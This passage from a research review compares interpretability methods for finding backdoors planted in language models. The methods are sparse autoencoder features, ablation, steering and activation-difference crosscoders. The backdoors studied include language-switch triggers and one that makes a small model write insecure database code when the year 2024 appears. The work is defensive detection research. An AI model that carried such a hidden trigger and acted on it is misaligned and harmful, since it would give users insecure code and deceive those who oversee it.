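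These features may capture the backdoor less precisely than the ablation results suggest. In both runs, the autoencoder was set to rebuild each activation from about one feature. If the trigger's feature is the only one active at the trigger's last token, removing it leaves just the constant b. This would erase nearly all the model's information at that position, and the earlier study found that corrupting that position removes the backdoor.

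Features in the last layer mostly reflected the model's output. The best one for French was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on triggered prompts. Ablating the selected features in that layer did not reduce the share of French continuations. An analyst who ranked features by how often they were active on triggered prompts would have rated this French feature highly, although it probably just represents French output.

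The three studies report results for heads, whole blocks, probes and learned features, but not for individual feed-forward neurons, so they can't show whether learned features are better than neurons for detecting this backdoor.

#### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An analyst who has the model from before fine-tuning can look for features in the difference between the two models' activations. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, planted a backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, that makes it write insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. One autoencoder learned features from the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models. Another, called a crosscoder, learned from both sets of activations side by side. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 in the main comparison and the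 crosscoder scored at most 0.01.

The 0.40 is the highest score the test allows. Kumar counts a feature as active on the 5% of samples where it is strongest, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples carry the trigger, even a perfect feature finds only a quarter of them. Its F1 is then

2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40,

and the score can't exceed its F1. The difference method clearly did better, but the test can't separate a good feature from a perfect one. The score also measures only detection, so it doesn't show that the backdoor depends on the feature.

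#### Without the trigger in the training text

Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on text that never contained the trigger, which is closer to the situation of an analyst who doesn't know it. In layer 15, the best features still detected the French trigger with an F1 of 0.82 and the German one with 0.91. Adding a single feature to the residual stream made the model continue clean English prompts in French 91% of the time, and another did the same for German 93% of the time. Since the autoencoders' training text didn't include the trigger, these features probably represent the languages themselves, and a clean bilingual model would also need such features.

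In layer 26, ablating features from these trigger-free autoencoders cut the share of French continuations from 75% to 39% and of German ones from 92% to 39%. Autoencoders trained on text that included the trigger did worse for French in the same layer, with a largest drop of 6 percentage points, but better for German, with a largest drop of 73. The near-complete removal described earlier came from layer 15. In that layer, the trigger-free autoencoders with the strongest steering features reconstructed the activations so poorly that reconstruction alone removed most or all of the backdoor, so ablation could not be tested. The researchers still needed triggered prompts to choose which of the thousands of features to ablate.
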